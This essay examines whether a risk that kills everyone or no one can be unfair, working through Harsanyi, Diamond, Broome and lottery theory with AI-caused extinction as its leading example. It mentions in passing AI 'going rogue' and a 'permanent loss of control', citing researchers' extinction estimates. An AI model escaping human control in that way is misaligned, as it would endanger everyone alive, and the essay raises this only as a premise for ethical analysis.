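# Fairness and equal risk when a catastrophe would kill everyone

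## Setting out a risk that everyone shares

Ethicists, economists and risk analysts study how to judge acts that expose people to a chance of death. Their simplest measure is the expected number of deaths, which is the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. Acts with the same expected number can treat people very differently. For example, a city can build a levee that makes one district safe from floods and leaves the rest unprotected, or it can build a longer system that lowers the risk everywhere without eliminating it anywhere. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, use this example to show why a society might judge the single levee to be worse on grounds of equity.

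Much of the theory of fairness under risk starts from cases in which some people do worse than others. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to ways of judging policies that treat giving a good to one person outright and tossing a fair coin for it as equally good. The philosopher John Broome holds that unfairness arises when some people get less of what they have a claim to than others do. Both accounts compare one person with another. A catastrophe that kills either everyone or no one gives each person the same chance of death, so there seems to be no difference between people to compare. If unfairness lies in unequal chances, can a risk that everyone shares equally be unfair?

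Human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is a current example. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran groups it with asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions, because everyone's risk depends on the same event, such as an asteroid hitting or AI going rogue. People in the AI industry take the possibility seriously. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

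A risk that kills either everyone or no one is an idealisation, however. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has now joined its board, told readers in the same week that "most people could die" after a permanent loss of control. If some people had a better chance of surviving than others, the risk would no longer be equal, and an objection like Diamond's could apply again. The pure case is still the right place to begin, because it removes that inequality.

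### The risk as a table

A table can represent such a risk. It lists the possible states of the world, which are the ways things may turn out, described so that exactly one of them will come about. For each state, it gives a probability and what happens to each person. This table is a social prospect, a term that Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, also uses for the options a social planner chooses between.

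The table yields two kinds of number. The first is each person's individual risk, which is her probability of dying, whatever happens to the others. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the states in which she dies. The second is the probability of each possible death toll, which comes from counting the deaths in each state. Gajdos and colleagues call these the risk profile for individuals and the risk profile for fatalities. The expected number of deaths always equals the sum of the individual risks, regardless of who dies with whom.

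Three small cases show how much this sum leaves out. In each, Ada and Ben are the only people affected, and a fair coin determines which of two states occurs.

| State of the world | Fixed victim: Ada | Fixed victim: Ben | Lottery: Ada | Lottery: Ben | Shared risk: Ada | Shared risk: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (probability 1/2) | lives | dies | lives | dies | dies | dies |
| Tails (probability 1/2) | lives | dies | dies | lives | lives | lives |
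| Individual risk | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each case has one expected death. With the fixed victim, Ben dies however the coin lands. In the lottery, the coin toss determines which of the two people dies. In the shared risk, it determines whether both die or neither does.

The trio is standard in welfare economics. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) takes it from a 1997 paper by Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, where the entries are incomes of 0 and 1 instead of death and life. *Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens, 2014) gives a version about food safety, with three people and three equally likely states. Contaminated milk or eggs may cause a rare outbreak that hits everybody (correlated risk), isolated deaths that could happen to anyone (anti-correlated risk, in his simplified table), or deaths only among a known group such as the elderly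 (focused risk). These correspond to the shared risk, the lottery and the fixed victim, respectively.

Each column of such a table gives one person's prospects, and a judgement that starts there is ex ante, meaning that it is based on people's chances before anyone knows the outcome. Each row gives one outcome for everybody, and a judgement that starts there is ex post. The term "ex post" is slightly misleading because, as Bovens remarks, an ex post evaluation also takes place before the coin lands, but is based on how each possible outcome would look.

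A judge who considers only individual risks finds (1/2, 1/2) in both the lottery and the shared risk, and so cannot tell them apart. A judge who considers only outcomes, and does not mind who dies, sees one death and one survivor in every state of both the lottery and the fixed victim, and so misses the difference that the coin made for Ben. Gajdos and Maurin conclude that a reasonable ranking has to draw on both individual risks and outcomes.

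### Two kinds of complaint

A ranking of prospects is made from an impartial standpoint, but unfairness is usually something that a particular person can object to in an act. A complaint is an objection that a person can make on her own behalf. Ben, as the fixed victim, has two complaints. His comparative complaint is that he is treated worse than Ada, because he gets certain death while she gets safety. His non-comparative complaint is that the act kills him, and he could make this complaint however the act treated Ada.

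Stefánsson gives an example of a comparative complaint that concerns only chances. Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and Bogart has a two-thirds chance. The available resources could raise either man's chance by ten percentage points, but not both. The two men are alike in every other respect that matters. One could justify helping Ahmed by telling Bogart that he is already more likely to live. Stefánsson argues that no similar justification could be given to Ahmed for helping Bogart.

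Curran uses a different comparison in her work on contractualism, the moral theory on which an act is right if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. In her usage, a person has a complaint whenever another option open to the agent would leave that person better off. Judged ex ante, the size of the complaint is the gap between the person's expected well-being with the policy and without it. This is a non-comparative complaint in the sense above, because it compares two options for one person rather than one person with another. When everyone shares the same risk, Ada cannot complain that Ben has a better chance than she does, but she may well be able to complain that some other policy would give her a better chance.

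### Why a shared risk means equal odds

A shared risk kills everyone or no one. When a risk is independent, one person's death makes no one else's more or less likely. Statisticians measure how closely two people's deaths are linked with a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means the deaths are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that either both people die or neither does.

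When people's deaths are perfectly correlated, their risks of dying are equal. If Ada dies in exactly the states in which Ben dies, then their deaths are the same event, so they have the same probability. The same argument applies to a whole population, so each person's risk of dying from the catastrophe is the probability of the catastrophe. Nobody has to arrange this equality, as the organiser of a lottery must.

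What happens when the odds differ makes the point from the other side. Suppose that Ada's risk is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/4. Their deaths overlap as much as possible if Ben dies only in states in which Ada dies too. Even so, there remains a probability of 1/4 that Ada dies alone. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give the general limit. For two risks p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the larger and neither of them 0 or 1, the highest possible correlation is

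√[ p₂(1 − p₁) / ( p₁(1 − p₂) ) ].

For Ada and Ben this comes to about 0.58, and it reaches 1 only when p₁ and p₂ are the same.

However, equal risks need not be positively correlated. In the lottery, Ada and Ben have the same risk but never die together, and the correlation is −1. Bernard and colleagues build three further tables in which each of two people has a risk of 3/8. The chance that both die is 0, 1/8 and 3/8 in the three tables, and the correlations are −0.6, about −0.07 and 1 respectively. Knowing each person's risk is therefore not enough to tell which table is correct.

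Gajdos and colleagues give a less abstract example. Four passengers are on a sinking boat, and the lifeboat holds two. The skipper can draw lots for the places, or he can let all four board and accept an even chance that the overloaded lifeboat sinks. Each passenger's risk of death is 1/2 either way, so the two plans are equivalent to a passenger who considers only her own odds. But exactly two people die if the skipper draws lots, while either all four die or none do if everyone boards.

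### Eight billion people at 10% each

With large numbers the gap becomes enormous. Take 8 billion people, each with an individual risk of 10%. The expected number of deaths is 800 million, whether the risks are independent or shared. The spread around that average depends on correlation. If N people each face a risk p, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the death toll is

N p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

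The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter around their average, is the square root of the variance. If the risks are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is N p(1 − p), or 720 million, so the standard deviation is about 27,000. If everyone shares the same risk, ρ is 1 and the variance is N² p(1 − p), so the standard deviation is 8 billion times 0.3, or 2.4 billion.

| | Independent risks | Shared risk |
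|---|---|---|
| Individual risk | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 800 million |
| Standard deviation | about 27,000 | 2.4 billion |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically nil | 90% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically nil | 10% |

If 8 billion people each face an independent 10% risk of death, the probability that nobody dies is a decimal point followed by about 366 million zeros before the first nonzero digit. The death toll will almost certainly be within 100,000 of 800 million. If they share a single 10% risk, either everyone dies or nobody does, so a toll of 800 million cannot occur.

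Curran makes the same observation about a medical case. A cheap pill would remove a 0.005% risk of fatal disease from each of 100 million people. If the risks are independent, one can reasonably expect the pill to save about 5,000 lives. If either all of them or none of them will fall ill, the average number of lives saved is still 5,000, but Curran denies that anyone should expect to save 5,000, because there is no possible outcome in which that many people die.

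Even a small correlation makes the death toll vary far more than it would if the risks were independent. With ρ at only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 240 million, some nine thousand times the independent figure. A disaster that would kill most people but not all is therefore much closer to the shared case than to separate accidents, at least in the spread of its death toll. Some people want to avoid such a spread even when the expected number of deaths is the same, a preference known as catastrophe aversion since Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980).

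The 10% figure is an illustration chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate of the risk from AI, because estimates differ too widely to supply one. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers. Their median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. (The figure in Kauk's title is the median answer of 241 AI models, whose answers he thinks likely echo their training data.) The survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, so these numbers are not probabilities that everyone dies. Someone who puts the chance of a shared catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can still agree that it is the same for every person alive.

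To see whether this equality answers every complaint, we can first compare people's chances, since the doubt about fairness began there. We can then compare their claims, because people with equal chances may still fail to get what someone owes them. Next are outcomes, where the lottery and the shared risk differ, and stakes, because people who face the same odds may have very different amounts to lose. After these comparisons, we can ask what each person may object to on her own behalf, without comparing herself to others, and finally who had the right to take the risk and whether anyone agreed to it.

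## Comparing people's chances: Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Diamond was objecting to a theorem by another economist, John Harsanyi, which is meant to show that anyone who accepts a few modest assumptions about rational choice must judge policies by adding up people's utilities. Diamond replied that this method ignores whether people have a fair chance. The dispute bears on shared risks because it concerns whether unequal chances are a ground for complaint. If they are, a risk that everyone shares equally avoids one kind of unfairness, and we can ask how far that goes towards justifying it. Otherwise, equal odds are no defence of the risk.

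### Harsanyi's theorem

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace the theorem to two papers, from 1953 and 1955, in which Harsanyi based a measure of social welfare on the decision theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. In that theory, a person's utilities are numbers attached to outcomes, and she prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If Ada's utility is 1 for living and 0 for dying, a 90% chance of survival has an expected utility of 0.9.

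Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, relied on three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among prospects follow the rules of expected utility.
2. The ranking of prospects from society's point of view follows the same rules.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

The conclusion is that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

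W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

These premises alone allow some of the weights to be negative. A stronger version of the third premise, ex ante Pareto, prevents this. Under ex ante Pareto, a prospect that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone is better overall. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes this principle as an expression of ethical individualism, because it makes the moral ranking depend only on how good prospects are for individuals.

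The sum follows from applying the premises to a coin toss. The third premise implies that the social value of a prospect depends only on the list of people's expected utilities, because everyone is indifferent between two prospects with the same list. If a fair coin decides between prospects P and Q, the first premise implies that each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between her expected utilities for P and Q. The second premise implies that the social value of the toss is halfway between the social values of P and Q. The same holds for biased coins, with other proportions in place of one half. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities fits this pattern, plus perhaps a constant that does not affect the ranking.

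Harsanyi later called the philosophical assumptions behind the theorem "almost trivial", in a passage that Mongin (1994) quotes. Others doubted that the theorem supports utilitarianism. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Amartya Sen criticised the theorem as hardly relevant to social ethics. The numbers in the theorem represent preferences among gambles, and they may not measure how well off people are. Diamond's objection applies to any sum of this kind, whether or not they do.

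If Ada and Ben have equal weights, and each has a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying, the expected sum of their utilities is the expected number of survivors. This is the same for the fixed victim, the lottery and the shared risk.

The tie between the fixed victim and the lottery comes from the independence axiom, a rule of expected utility that Harsanyi took from the economist Jacob Marschak and regarded as the decisive one. Under this axiom, if two prospects, Q and Q′, are equally good, then mixing Q with a third prospect P is exactly as good as mixing Q′ with P at the same probabilities. Let Q be "Ada gets the good" and Q′ be "Ben gets the good", and suppose that society is indifferent between them. Let P also be "Ada gets the good". An even mixture of P and Q gives the good to Ada for certain, while an even mixture of P and Q′ is a fair coin toss between Ada and Ben. By the axiom,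 the two mixtures are equally good, so tossing the coin is no better than giving the good to Ada outright.

### Diamond's example

Diamond (1967) rejected this conclusion in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper. Epstein and Segal (1992) retell his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A society consists of two identical individuals, A and B, and its government has one indivisible unit of a good. The government can either give the good to A or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Exactly one person gets the good either way, and society is indifferent as to which one, but only the coin toss gives B what Diamond called a "fair shake".

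The objection is to the second premise, that society's ranking follows the rules of expected utility, and not to the first. There is a good reason to treat individuals and society differently here. If someone likes tea and coffee equally, tossing a coin between them doesn't benefit her, because no part of her loses out when the coin lands. But when society is indifferent between giving the good to Ada and giving it to Ben, Ada strongly prefers one option and Ben strongly prefers the other, and society is indifferent only because their interests balance.

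Epstein and Segal build this difference into a theorem. They replace the independence axiom for society with two other rules, both about options that society finds equally good. The first, which is weaker than the axiom, says that swapping the odds in a lottery between two such options makes it no better or worse. For example, odds of one third and two thirds are as good as the reverse. The second rule applies only if some individual prefers one option and another individual prefers the other. It says that an even coin toss between the options is then strictly better than either, which contradicts the independence axiom. Together with the usual conditions on individuals, a strong form of the Pareto premise and a technical continuity condition, these rules imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, which includes squares and products as well as a plain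 sum. One can therefore accept Diamond's objection and still rank every prospect consistently.

One such case reached court after a ship sank in 1841. A seaman named Holmes had helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots. The judge at his trial, whose opinion Epstein and Segal quote, held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against "partiality and oppression". Diamond shares only the first reason. The second would make a lottery useful even if giving the losers a chance of survival had no value in itself.

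### Harsanyi's defence of the premise

In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) defended the disputed premise as a requirement of rationality that is compelling for serious policy decisions. The relevant part of the premise is the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) state a similar condition called State Dominance, under which one prospect is at least as good overall as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world.

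The sure-thing principle is hard to deny in the abstract. Suppose that a hospital has one kidney, that Ada and Ben need it equally, and that the hospital can either give it to Ada or toss a coin. If the coin lands heads, Ada gets the kidney, as she would have without the toss. If it lands tails, Ben gets it, which is equally good. So someone who prefers the toss does so even though it cannot lead to a better allocation. But this argument works only if who gets the kidney is all that matters about an outcome. Diamond thought it also matters whether the person who goes without had a chance. The principle makes Harsanyi's position consistent, but it cannot show that Diamond was wrong about this.

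In a second argument, Harsanyi grants for the moment that random selection has some value. As Epstein and Segal report, he asked in 1975 why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Nobody thinks it would be an improvement to reshuffle people's genes at random, because chance has already distributed them once. Epstein and Segal agree, and reply that their rule calls for a lottery only where society is still indifferent about who gets what. Once nature has distributed the genes, people no longer have equal claims to the best ones.

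Their reply is less convincing in another of their cases. One of two people must go to war, and they are alike except that one has green eyes and the other blue. Before birth, each had some chance of having green eyes, so a rule of always drafting the green-eyed person looks like a lottery that has already taken place. Epstein and Segal answer that this depends on whether society is now indifferent about which of the two to draft, but their model leaves open both that question and the date from which to count chances. This gap matters because, if the count starts early enough, almost any discrimination by birth can pass for a fair lottery.

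A shared risk does not have this problem, because Ada and Ben have equal chances whatever starting date we use and whatever we have learned since.

### Why not toss the coin again?

The timing of chances also raises a puzzle about ordinary lotteries. Suppose the coin has landed and Ada has won the kidney. She is now certain to get it and Ben is certain not to, which is the position the lottery was supposed to avoid. Any reason to toss the coin the first time seems to be a reason to toss it again, and so on forever.

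Epstein and Segal, who credit Broome with the point, answer that Ben has had his chance. A planner who ignores this acts as if nobody had tossed a coin. They illustrate the mistake with a planner who has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to share between two people. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. The planner ranks plans by multiplying the two people's expected utilities. Her best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person then has an even chance of a utility of 12 or 2, so each expected utility is 7 and the product is 49.

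Suppose the first person wins the coin toss for the health. If the planner now multiplies afresh, keeping to her plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, while giving all the money to the loser scores 10 × 3 = 30, so she will break her plan. She can avoid this by still counting the outcome if the coin had landed the other way, in which the first person would have had 2 and the second 12. Averaged over both outcomes, keeping to the plan still scores 7 × 7 = 49, and switching the money scores only 6 × 7.5 = 45.

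Diamond's view can therefore survive the puzzle, but only if the planner cares about what might have happened and did not, which violates the sure-thing principle. The puzzle does not arise when the risk is shared. Once the coin has landed, either both people are certain to die or both are certain to live, so their chances are still equal and there is no inequality that might justify a second toss.

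### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome proposed a way to keep both the sure-thing principle and the preference for the lottery. On his view, as Bradley and Stefánsson describe it, the description of an outcome should include how it came about. "Ada gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ada gets the kidney because the doctor picked her" are then different outcomes, and the second is worse because it is unfair to Ben. The lottery therefore has a better outcome in every state, so preferring it doesn't violate the sure-thing principle.

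Bradley and Stefánsson think this is partly right, but object that it leaves open how exactly to redescribe the outcomes, and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. Redescribing outcomes also creates a problem for Harsanyi's side, because a premise that looked almost trivial when outcomes listed only who got what becomes much less informative if an outcome can include any fact about how people came to get it. If a planner may add whatever features she needs to justify her preferences, the premise no longer excludes anything. Broome avoids this by giving an independent account of when people suffer unfairness, based on their claims.

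Including unfairness in the descriptions of the outcomes doesn't change how the three cases compare on unequal chances. In the fixed-victim case, the description would say that Ben died having had no chance of survival while Ada was safe. The lottery and the shared risk give Ada and Ben equal chances, so their outcomes have no unfairness of this kind to include.

### How much is a chance worth?

Bradley and Stefánsson instead assume that Diamond was right and ask what attitudes to risk and inequality would make the lottery better. Their answer relies on two quantities. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that is exactly as good for the person as the gamble. The equality equivalent of an unequal distribution is the amount that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good for society as that distribution.

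In their example, a planner can give $100 to Ann or Bob outright or toss a coin for it. If neither of them minds risk, the toss is worth a certain $50 to each (the certainty equivalent). Suppose the planner dislikes inequality and regards "$100 for one and nothing for the other" as only as good as $40 each (the equality equivalent). By ex ante Pareto, the toss is as good as $50 each, so it is better than the outright gift. But if Ann and Bob dislike risk so much that the toss is worth only $40 to each, and the planner does not mind inequality, the outright gift is better. In general, when the two people have the same attitude to risk, the lottery is better if and only if the equality equivalent is lower than the certainty equivalent, meaning that society dislikes inequality more than individuals dislike risk.

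The condition is hard to meet under some theories of rational risk-taking. In rank-dependent utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, a cautious person gives a good chance less weight than its probability. Bradley and Stefánsson consider the case in which the weight is the square of the probability. A half chance of a kidney is then worth a quarter as much as a certain kidney, so two half chances together are worth only half as much. A planner who wants to maximise total good should therefore not hold the lottery. She will favour it only if she dislikes inequality enough to outweigh this loss, and Bradley and Stefánsson find no independent reason why she should. Some theorists fit people's actual choices with a function that gives extra weight to small chances and less weight to large ones. A planner who adds up benefits this way might hold a lottery among three patients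 but not between two, a distinction Diamond did not intend.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory on which a chance is itself a good, with diminishing returns. Going from no chance to a half chance then does more for a person than going from a half chance to certainty. A lottery that gives two people a half chance each is therefore better than giving one of them certainty and the other no chance, even without any special dislike of inequality. They point out that the same assumption explains people's well-known preference for gambles with known odds over gambles with unknown odds.

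The weakest part of Bradley and Stefánsson's theory is the claim that a chance is good for a person even if nothing comes of it, and whether or not she wants it. The known pattern of choices supports this claim only to the extent that people prefer what is good for them. If a chance does more good for bold people than for anxious ones, the theory also implies that an unequal lottery may do the most good overall, which Diamond might not welcome.

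None of these attitudes distinguishes the lottery from the shared risk, because Ada and Ben each have a half chance of survival in both. If the two prospects are equally good for Ada and equally good for Ben, then by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. A theory that values chances in this way puts the same value on a coin toss that picks one victim as on one that kills both people or neither.

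### Can a distribution of risk be unfair at all?

In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal denies that fairness applies directly to the distribution of prospects and risks. He holds that equalising people's prospects has no value in itself, and that distributive justice is concerned only with what people end up with. He presents this as a challenge to Diamond and many other philosophers, including Broome.

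Eyal gives two examples. Some ways of preventing HIV infection are more cost-effective than antiretroviral treatment, but many people would say it is unfair to spend the whole budget on prevention and leave infected patients without hope. They would also say that a given gap between the richest and the poorest is more unfair if a racial minority is overrepresented among the poor. Eyal has to deny that the unequal prospects in these cases are unfair in themselves, but he can still say that they are signs of something else that is wrong, such as past discrimination.

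The judge's second reason in the Holmes case, that lotteries keep prejudice and corruption out of the decision, can help him explain why lotteries seem fair. But that reason doesn't apply if an official who has no preference between Ada and Ben gives the kidney to Ada because her name comes first in the alphabet. Anyone who still thinks Ben should have had a chance must be relying on something closer to Diamond's view. I think most people would agree that he should have, though someone who accepts the alphabetical choice has little reason to give up Eyal's position.

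If Eyal is right, unequal chances are no ground for complaint, but equal chances don't count in a gamble's favor either. This makes the view less useful to a defender of shared risks than it may appear. Someone who says that a gamble with everyone's life is fair because everyone faces the same odds is relying on Diamond's claim that equal chances matter to fairness.

### A formula for unequal chances

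Suppose, then, that unequal chances do count against a prospect. A simple formula shows what follows. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for people's individual risks, and let

V = −(sum of the individual risks) − w × (sum of the gaps between them).

The gap for each pair of people is the difference between their risks. The weight w is a positive number that sets how much inequality counts relative to an expected death. If w were 0, the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's sum for people whose lives count equally. The table uses w = 1/2.

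| Prospect for Ada and Ben | Sum of risks | Gap | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed victim | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Lottery | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shared risk | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both face 0.1% | 0.002 | 0 | −0.002 |
| Both face 90% | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Ada faces 0, Ben 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Both face 10% | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The formula penalises choosing a fixed victim, as Diamond would want, but not holding a lottery or sharing the risk. A shared risk gives Ada and Ben equal chances, so Ada cannot complain that her odds are worse than Ben's.

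But the gap is zero whether both people face a risk of 0.1% or 90%. For 8 billion people, the first means 8 million expected deaths and the second 7.2 billion. A uniform risk of extinction from AI would pass a test for equal chances at either level. With the weight used here, the uniform 90% risk even comes out worse than the fixed victim, although it involves no inequality. A gap of zero rules out one comparative complaint, but it doesn't show whether the risk is too high.

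The last two rows of the table show a further problem. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and Ada has a shelter that would certainly save her, but Ben has none. The authorities could make their chances equal by closing the shelter, which would raise Ada's risk from 0 to 10% and leave Ben's at 10%. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for removing an inequality by making the better-off person worse off without helping anyone. Piller notes in *Treating Broome Fairly* that equality in general allows for levelling down.

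With a weight of 1/2, closing the shelter still lowers V, from −0.15 to −0.2. With a weight above 1, closing it would raise V. The problem gets worse with more people. If Ada is safe and nine others each face 10%, there are nine gaps, and exposing her raises V from −1.35 to −1 even with a weight of 1/2. To prevent this in a population of N people, the weight has to be below 1/(N − 1).

Other formulas avoid the problem. Epstein and Segal discuss one that takes the square of people's average utility and subtracts a multiple of the variance. For two people, with the strongest dislike of inequality the formula allows, the score is the product of their chances of survival. Fixing the victim scores 1 × 0 = 0 and the lottery scores ½ × ½ = ¼, so the lottery is better. With the shelter open, the score is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and closing it lowers the score to 0.81. Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, favours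 adding up the square roots of people's expected utilities. This sum also rises when a chance is shared, and never rises when one is taken away. Nzitat (2001), in *From equality to inequality*, argues that each conception of equal treatment has its own welfare function, and that neither science nor ethics can show which is best. Even so, a function that can rank closing the shelter above leaving it open has a clear defect.

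If only Ada has a shelter, closing it would mean that a catastrophe that would have spared her kills everyone. Her chance of survival would fall from 100% to 90%, and Ben's would not change. Closing the shelter would remove only Ben's complaint that Ada was safer than he was. It would also give Ada a new complaint, that her own chance of survival fell, which doesn't depend on any comparison with Ben.

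## Comparing people's claims, and what a lottery can answer

Equal chances are not always fair. Suppose two colleagues finish a shared task early, so one of them can go home. One worked on it for nine hours and the other for one. A coin toss would give them the same chance of an afternoon off, but the colleague who did most of the work could reasonably object. Piller uses cases like this to explain Broome's theory, in which fairness depends on what people are owed as well as on their odds. The theory favours shared risks more clearly than Diamond's objection did. On Broome's account, a coin toss that kills both people or neither is fairer than one that decides which of them dies.

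### What a claim is

Some reasons for giving a good to a particular person are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these claims. If a hospital promised Ada its last kidney, she has a claim to it. If she is a surgeon who would go on to save other people, that may also be a good reason to choose her, but it isn't a claim, because the hospital doesn't owe her the kidney for that reason.

Broome has no complete theory of where claims come from. As Piller reports, he mentions needs, debts of gratitude, and rights such as property rights or a right to life, and otherwise relies on our ordinary understanding of claims. A need is not always enough to create a claim. Someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim to one from a neighbour she has helped, but not from strangers.

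We also have to settle what people have a claim to. If they have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient's claim to a scarce treatment is stronger than an old patient's. If they have a claim only to medical attention when they are ill, the two patients' claims are equal.

In a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the good at stake is survival. People can't have claims against an asteroid, but they may have claims against a government that could deflect it. The claims are easier to identify when a group knowingly does something that might kill everyone else, because each person has a right to life and the group is putting their lives at risk. We can start by assuming that Ada's claim to survive is exactly as strong as Ben's.

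### Fairness as proportion

Broome's principle is that claims should be "satisfied in proportion to their strength". Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes this as a formula. If several people have claims to a good that comes in P units, then

a person's fair share = P × (strength of her claim) / (sum of the strengths of all the claims).

Suppose Ann's claim to some grain is twice as strong as Bryant's. If there are 12 bushels, Ann should get 8 and Bryant 4. If there are only 3, Ann should get 2 and Bryant 1. Both are much worse off in the second case, but the division is just as fair. Fairness in this sense is relative, so we cannot tell whether Ann's share is fair without knowing Bryant's. Broome writes, in a passage quoted in Tomlin's *On Fairness and Claims* (2012), that fairness is concerned "only with relative satisfaction, not absolute satisfaction".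 He also thinks that claims should be met, other things equal, but he treats this satisfaction requirement as separate from fairness.

Claims also do not add up across people. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, because the one person's claim is as strong as that of each of the five. But he thinks we should save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good of saving them outweighs fairness.

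### Ranking the options when two claims are equal

Suppose again that Ada and Ben have equal claims to one kidney. The hospital can give it to neither, toss a coin, or give it to Ada outright. Broome ranks these options in that order, from fairest to least fair.

Piller explains the ranking by distinguishing two ways the hospital can treat Ada and Ben equally. It can give them equal chances, and it can give them equal results. Withholding the kidney does both, tossing a coin gives them only equal chances, and giving the kidney to Ada outright does neither. The lottery is therefore second best. Broome's main argument for his own theory was that no other theory explained the value of lotteries as well.

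The hospital should hold the lottery rather than throw the kidney away, because the benefit of saving a life outweighs the loss of fairness. Broome offers no formula for weighing the two, and sometimes the benefit is too small to outweigh the loss of fairness. In Piller's example, children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing would rather stay at home than watch a sibling win the coin toss. Two rival states might likewise prefer that neither of them get a prestigious project.

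### What a chance does for the loser

Broome describes the equal chance in a lottery as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". On one reading, the chance is a substitute for the good itself, so a 50% chance of a kidney stands in for half a kidney. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager defended a similar view in 1988, arguing that a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal probabilities. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, attributes the same view to Broome and rejects it.

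Henning's first example involves several hungry people and one can of food. If the organisers hand out can openers before allocating the can, each person should want an opener, since it will be useful if she gets the can. But it would be a "mean joke" to tell the losers that at least they each got an opener. They would have been no worse off if the organisers had given an opener only to the winner. Henning argues that, similarly, it makes sense to want a chance rather than none, but it does not follow that the chance is a benefit in its own right.

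In Henning's second example, a rescuer can either toss a coin to decide whether to save Ada or Ben, or save whichever of them he named earlier on a piece of paper, without any lottery. Ben doesn't know whose name is on the paper and thinks it is equally likely to be his or Ada's. If a chance were a good in addition to the prospect of survival, Ben would have a reason to pay for the coin toss. Henning thinks Ben has no such reason. Even if the paper also gives Ben an equal chance, all he has received is ignorance, and being "left in the dark about your prospects" can hardly satisfy a claim.

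Piller replies that Henning has misread Broome. On Piller's reading, a lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, because it treats people equally in one respect, but it does not partly satisfy anyone's claim. Henning's examples then don't count against Broome's theory, since it does not need chances to be goods. Broome's text does not entirely support this reading, because he says that a lottery works only if a chance "counts as a surrogate satisfaction of her claim". Piller takes this to mean that chances are relevant to whether we have treated people equally.

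Piller's version is easier to defend, but it offers the loser less. If Ben loses the coin toss, his equal chance means that the hospital's procedure did not favour Ada, but not that he received part of what the hospital owed him.

David Wasserman goes further. His 1996 paper *Let Them Eat Chances* argues that a lottery can express respect for people's equal status but has no value as a distribution. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, alludes to that title when he says that nobody can eat a chance. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, objects that this view cannot explain how we should treat people when chances come one after another. Suppose Ada has already had a chance of a kidney and lost, and only she or Ben can have a chance of the next one. It seems to be Ben's turn. If a chance that comes to nothing gives Ada nothing, it is hard to see why her earlier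 chance should count. Gerard Vong has also criticised Broome's lotteries as unfair in cases that extend over time, and Le Blevennec (2023) responds to him in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*.

Lazenby agrees with Broome that giving someone a chance satisfies their claim in a way, but disagrees about how much this counts. Broome weighs the fairness of a lottery against the fairness of the outcome, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. Lazenby puts the fairness of the outcome first and lets chances matter only when they do not conflict with it. The two views differ most clearly when one claim is stronger than another.

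### Weighted lotteries

Broome holds that stronger claims should not simply override weaker ones, which also need some satisfaction. When the good can't be divided, he proposes a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of her claim. In Sharadin's example, if Ann's claim to a donor heart is twice as strong as Bryant's, she should get a 2/3 chance and he 1/3.

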